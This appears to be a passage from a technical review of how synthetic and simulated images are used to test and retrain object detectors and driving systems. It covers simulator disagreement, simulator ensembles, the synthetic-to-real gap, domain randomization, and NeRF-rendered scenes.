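Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, ran the same pedestrian-warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. A car drives along a straight street while a pedestrian crosses from the right. A genetic search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed, and produced 400 scenarios in each simulator. All of them ended in a collision or a near miss. The group counted a failure if the system also didn't detect the pedestrian, then ran every scenario in the other simulator:

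| Failures found in | Number | Failed again in the other simulator | Pedestrian detected there | No longer a near miss there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 45 | 106 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 0 | 24 |

Even the low figure for PreScan overstates how well its failures carried over to Pro-SiVIC. The system also failed in Pro-SiVIC in 38 (22%) of the 171 scenarios where it had detected the pedestrian in PreScan, so a failure in PreScan raised the chance of a failure in Pro-SiVIC only from 22% to 34%. In the other direction, none of the 164 scenarios without a failure in Pro-SiVIC failed in PreScan.

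Much of the disagreement arose because the cars and pedestrians moved differently in the two simulators and sometimes never came close to each other. A detector that processes still images doesn't have that problem. Among the scenarios that remained near misses, 63% of the PreScan failures recurred in the other simulator, while the system failed there in 25% of the scenarios where it had detected the pedestrian in PreScan. The group had removed buildings and shadows to keep the visual differences small, but the pedestrian was a man in one simulator and a woman in the other, with different clothes and a different way of running.

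The two simulators also led to different descriptions of the failures. A decision tree trained on the PreScan results linked most failures to a car speed above 68 km/h, while the tree for Pro-SiVIC linked them to the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only conclusion that held in both simulators was that the system failed whenever the car drove at 72 km/h or more. Training scenes generated from one tree would have been quite different from those generated from the other.

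Searching in several simulators at once finds more failures that recur. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested three systems that keep a car in its lane. Their method, MultiSim, works like this:

1. Generate a set of roads with different curves.
2. Drive each road in two simulators and score how close the car came to leaving its lane in each.
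3. Favour roads with bad scores in both and a small difference between the scores.
4. Recombine and change those roads, and repeat.

The group used three simulators in all and called a failure valid if it didn't depend on the simulator. On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found using two simulators were valid, compared with 47% from a search in one simulator. Merging the results of two separate searches gave 65%, so most of the improvement came from just adding a second simulator.

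If the rates were similar for an object detector, 500 counterexamples from one simulator would include about 265 that depend on that simulator, while 500 from a joint search would include about 150. However, a joint search has to run every scene twice. Sorokin and colleagues reduced this extra work with a random forest that predicts when the simulators will disagree, so the search can skip those roads. This also raised the median number of valid failures.

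Neither group retrained its system. Their results show that failures in one simulator can be a poor guide to failures in another, but a scene doesn't have to cause failures in every simulator to be useful for training. A hidden car that the detector misses in only one simulator could still help it learn to detect hidden cars.

### How large is the synthetic-to-real gap?

The gap varies too much between tasks for one number to describe it. In their review of the field, *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) describe the loss of accuracy as often substantial and attribute it to differences in object appearance, backgrounds, sensors and scene layout.

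A recent factory experiment gives more detail. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition*, trained the detector YOLOv8n on 19,110 rendered images of hands putting together a metal vacuum pump. They tested it on further rendered images and on 53,569 camera images of six people doing the job:

| Test images | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
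| Rendered | 99.5 | 98.5 |
| Camera, all | 97.4 | 75.5 |
| Camera, normal light | 97.9 | 85.3 |
| Camera, dim light | 96.9 | 65.7 |

The detector reported few false objects in camera images but missed a quarter of the real ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is reflections from the pump's metal surfaces, which are hard to render accurately. Recall on camera images of a second product, a modular laptop, was 87.7%.

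These figures partly reflect the dim light, which makes parts harder to see, so a detector trained on photographs would probably miss some of them too. The figures could also understate the gap. The camera images had labels for the objects present but no boxes, so a badly placed box could count as correct on them but not on the rendered images.

Comparing two detectors on the same photographs separates the effect of the training data from the difficulty of the test. In the fruit experiment by Hutter-Mironovova, training on 5,000 rendered images instead of 50 photographs lowered mAP by 32 points on plastic fruit and 24 on real fruit. Averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, the gap on plastic fruit widened to 37 points (0.504 against 0.875), so the detector trained on rendered images also drew less accurate boxes.

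Zhang and colleagues also found that training on rendered images hurt an image classifier much more than their detector. A classifier that judged the assembly step from the whole image was right 78.4% of the time after training on about 20,000 photographs, but only 31.2% after training on rendered images. The full system, which detects parts and then applies rules about their positions, reached 92.4% with rendered images alone. They attribute this to a classifier relying more on an image's overall appearance, including its lighting and background. If so, the results of Qraitem and colleagues may overstate the danger for detectors. But a detector also uses an object's surroundings, especially if most of the object is hidden.

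### Randomising the look

Domain randomization varies lighting, textures, backgrounds and poses so widely that no object is tied to a particular look. Ideally, camera images then fall within the range the detector has learned to handle. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that several studies found that adding variation worked better than adding realism.

Zhang and colleagues found that the accuracy of their step recognition fell from 92.4% to 76.6% when they used fixed instead of random lighting in the rendered training images, mainly on recordings made in dim light. The drop was larger, to 65.7%, when they left out realistic hand movements and rendered only the finished state of each step, with no moving hand to cover the parts. These figures are for the whole system, not the detector alone. Even with random lighting and realistic hand movements, recall was 23 points lower on camera images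 than on rendered ones.

When a detector is retrained on failing scenes, the randomization has to cover both ordinary and targeted scenes. If only the scenes with overlapping objects have strange textures, the detector can learn to associate those textures with overlap.

Another method, PASTA, adds variation that synthetic images lack. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different frequencies, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). According to Hofmeijer and colleagues, the amplitudes of fine detail vary less between synthetic images than between real ones, probably because synthetic textures are less varied. PASTA randomly varies the amplitudes and leaves the phases alone. Because the phases largely determine where edges lie, the objects keep their shapes and the bounding boxes still fit. According to the review, PASTA significantly improves detectors'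 performance on real images, especially when combined with ordinary augmentation.

Adversarial alignment can also teach a detector to ignore the rendered look. A second network learns to predict from the detector's internal features whether an image is rendered, while the detector learns features that prevent this. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite only limited gains for detectors, perhaps because the background fills most of an image and dominates the comparison. Alignment could even do harm in the overlap example. If every rendered image shows an overlap and almost no camera image does, features that reveal an overlap also reveal which images are rendered, so alignment would push the detector to discard them.

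### Translation and labels that no longer fit

Image translation makes rendered scenes look like photographs before training. It can remove obvious rendering artifacts, but it can also add artifacts from the image generator. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe a related problem with methods that use a diffusion model to make new camera images resemble the training data. Later work argued that the converted images may still look different to a network from both real images and the original training images.

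Translation can also change the objects, so the retraining study that turned AirSim scenes into street pictures needed a filter for missing cars. If the generator adds a car, that car has no bounding box, and training penalizes the detector for finding it.

Painting new objects into photographs has similar problems. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, the diffusion model sometimes produced no object, barely changed the background or removed an existing object. The researchers discarded these images by hand, leaving 3,539 of 3,580 in the main dataset.

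Even the remaining labels may have fitted badly. The detector Grounding DINO found 86% of the real objects and 84% of the generated ones at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but its AP averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 was 0.55 on the real objects and 0.20 on the generated ones. If each label covers the whole region the model was allowed to paint, loose labels would explain this pattern better than the paper's suggestion that the objects weren't realistic enough. For example, if an object fills 80% of that region's width and height, a perfect box around it has an IoU of 0.64 with the label, so it counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but wrong at 0.75. Training on such labels would teach a detector to draw boxes that are too large.

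Video-generating world models have the same weakness. They can show cars that aren't in a simulator's limited stock, but their images don't automatically come with bounding boxes. An engineer can give the generator a layout and use its boxes as labels, but those labels are wrong wherever the video departs from the layout. Another detector can draw the boxes instead, but it may miss the same hidden cars.

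### Scenes reconstructed from camera recordings

Neural rendering builds a scene from recorded camera images instead of 3D models. A neural radiance field (NeRF), a network trained on images of one place, can render views that the camera never recorded. Methods made for driving model other vehicles separately so that an engineer can move them. The rendered streets and cars look much more realistic than those in a game, but they are blurred and distorted where the reconstruction is poor.

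Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, measured how these artifacts affect three detectors that estimate the positions of objects in 3D. They reconstructed scenes from nuScenes, a large driving dataset, and compared each detector's results on real images and on renderings of the same views. One detector, FCOS3D, lost more than half its mAP on the renderings. The detectors' errors on the renderings were mostly missed objects and false detections, and the boxes they got right were only slightly less accurate than on real images. A search for failures in such scenes would therefore collect many that don't occur on the real images.

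Lindström and colleagues then fine-tuned the detectors to cope with the artifacts, in three ways:

| Change to the training images | Effect on rendered images | Effect on real images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise, blur, colour changes and lower resolution | Varied; little or no gain for FCOS3D | Better for FCOS3D, clearly worse for the detector PETR |
| Some images replaced by renderings of the same view | mAP up 74.1% for FCOS3D and 45.5% for PETR | Slightly worse for both |
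| Real images translated to look like renderings | Better for all, in several cases more than with actual renderings | Some loss of mAP for most models |

FCOS3D's original mAP on renderings was less than half its original mAP on real images. If the 74.1% is a relative increase, as it appears to be, the improved mAP on renderings was still at least 13% below the original mAP on real images (1.741 × 0.5 ≈ 0.87).

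The second method also avoids teaching the detector to associate a rendered look with overlaps. During fine-tuning, when a real image had a rendered counterpart, the program swapped in the counterpart with some probability, and both versions had the same labels. If the choice of which images to render doesn't depend on what they show, the detector can't use a rendered look to predict whether a car is hidden. Rendering only the scenes with overlaps would bring the problem back.

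These results suggest making the detector less sensitive to rendering artifacts before searching reconstructed scenes for failures. The remaining failures are then more likely to concern the scene itself. Lindström and colleagues also propose a measure that could serve as a check. They score the detections on the rendered image as if those on the real image were correct, then do the reverse, and average the two scores. A high average means that the detector behaves similarly on both images, including making the same mistakes. Fine-tuning on rendered images raised this agreement considerably.

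But the main comparison needs a real photograph of each view, which a rearranged scene doesn't have. Neural rendering couldn't reproduce lens flare and spray, so the group also left out night scenes and heavy rain, where a search would be likely to find failures.

### Mixing in real images or training in stages

Hofmeijer and colleagues write that even a few real images can make a large difference to a detector trained on synthetic ones. This may be because the real images correct shortcuts based on rendering artifacts. The review also cites evidence that detectors trained on real and on synthetic images differ mainly in their later layers, which combine simple features into objects. A few real images might be enough to change how those layers weigh the features, without the detector having to relearn edges and textures.

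Qraitem and colleagues propose training a network first on generated images alone, with equal numbers for every combination of class and background, and then on real images alone. Since each stage has only one kind of image, learning to tell generated images from real ones doesn't help the network. With the same number of generated images, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by up to 20% over earlier methods. On a dataset of faces in which age was strongly linked to gender, the gain over mixing real and generated images was more than 10%.

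For overlapping cars, the first stage would train the detector on rendered scenes with and without overlap, and the second on the 5,000 camera images. Because only 1% of the camera images show an overlap, the detector may lose in the second stage what it learned in the first. Qraitem and colleagues saw the same risk of relearning the original bias, so they combined the second stage with methods that give rare groups more weight.

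Training in stages doesn't guarantee an improvement. Hutter-Mironovova's mixed training was staged, with rendered fruit first and then 50 more passes through the photographs, and it seldom beat training on the photographs alone. On the stricter measure, 50 photographs and 1,000 rendered images gave an mAP about three points lower than the photographs alone, both on plastic fruit (0.844 against 0.875) and on real fruit (0.576 against 0.609). However, those rendered images didn't target a known failure, and 50 photographs of overlapping cars may be too few to teach a detector about hidden cars without simulated images.
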